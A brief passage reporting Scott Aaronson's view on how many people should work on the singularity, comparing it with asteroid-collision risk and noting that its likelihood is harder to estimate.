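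Aaronson saw nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to the singularity, just as others should perhaps worry about asteroid collisions, but he thought their work left everyone else with less need to do the same. How many people should work on the singularity depends on how likely it is, which is harder to estimate than the chance of an asteroid collision because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit.
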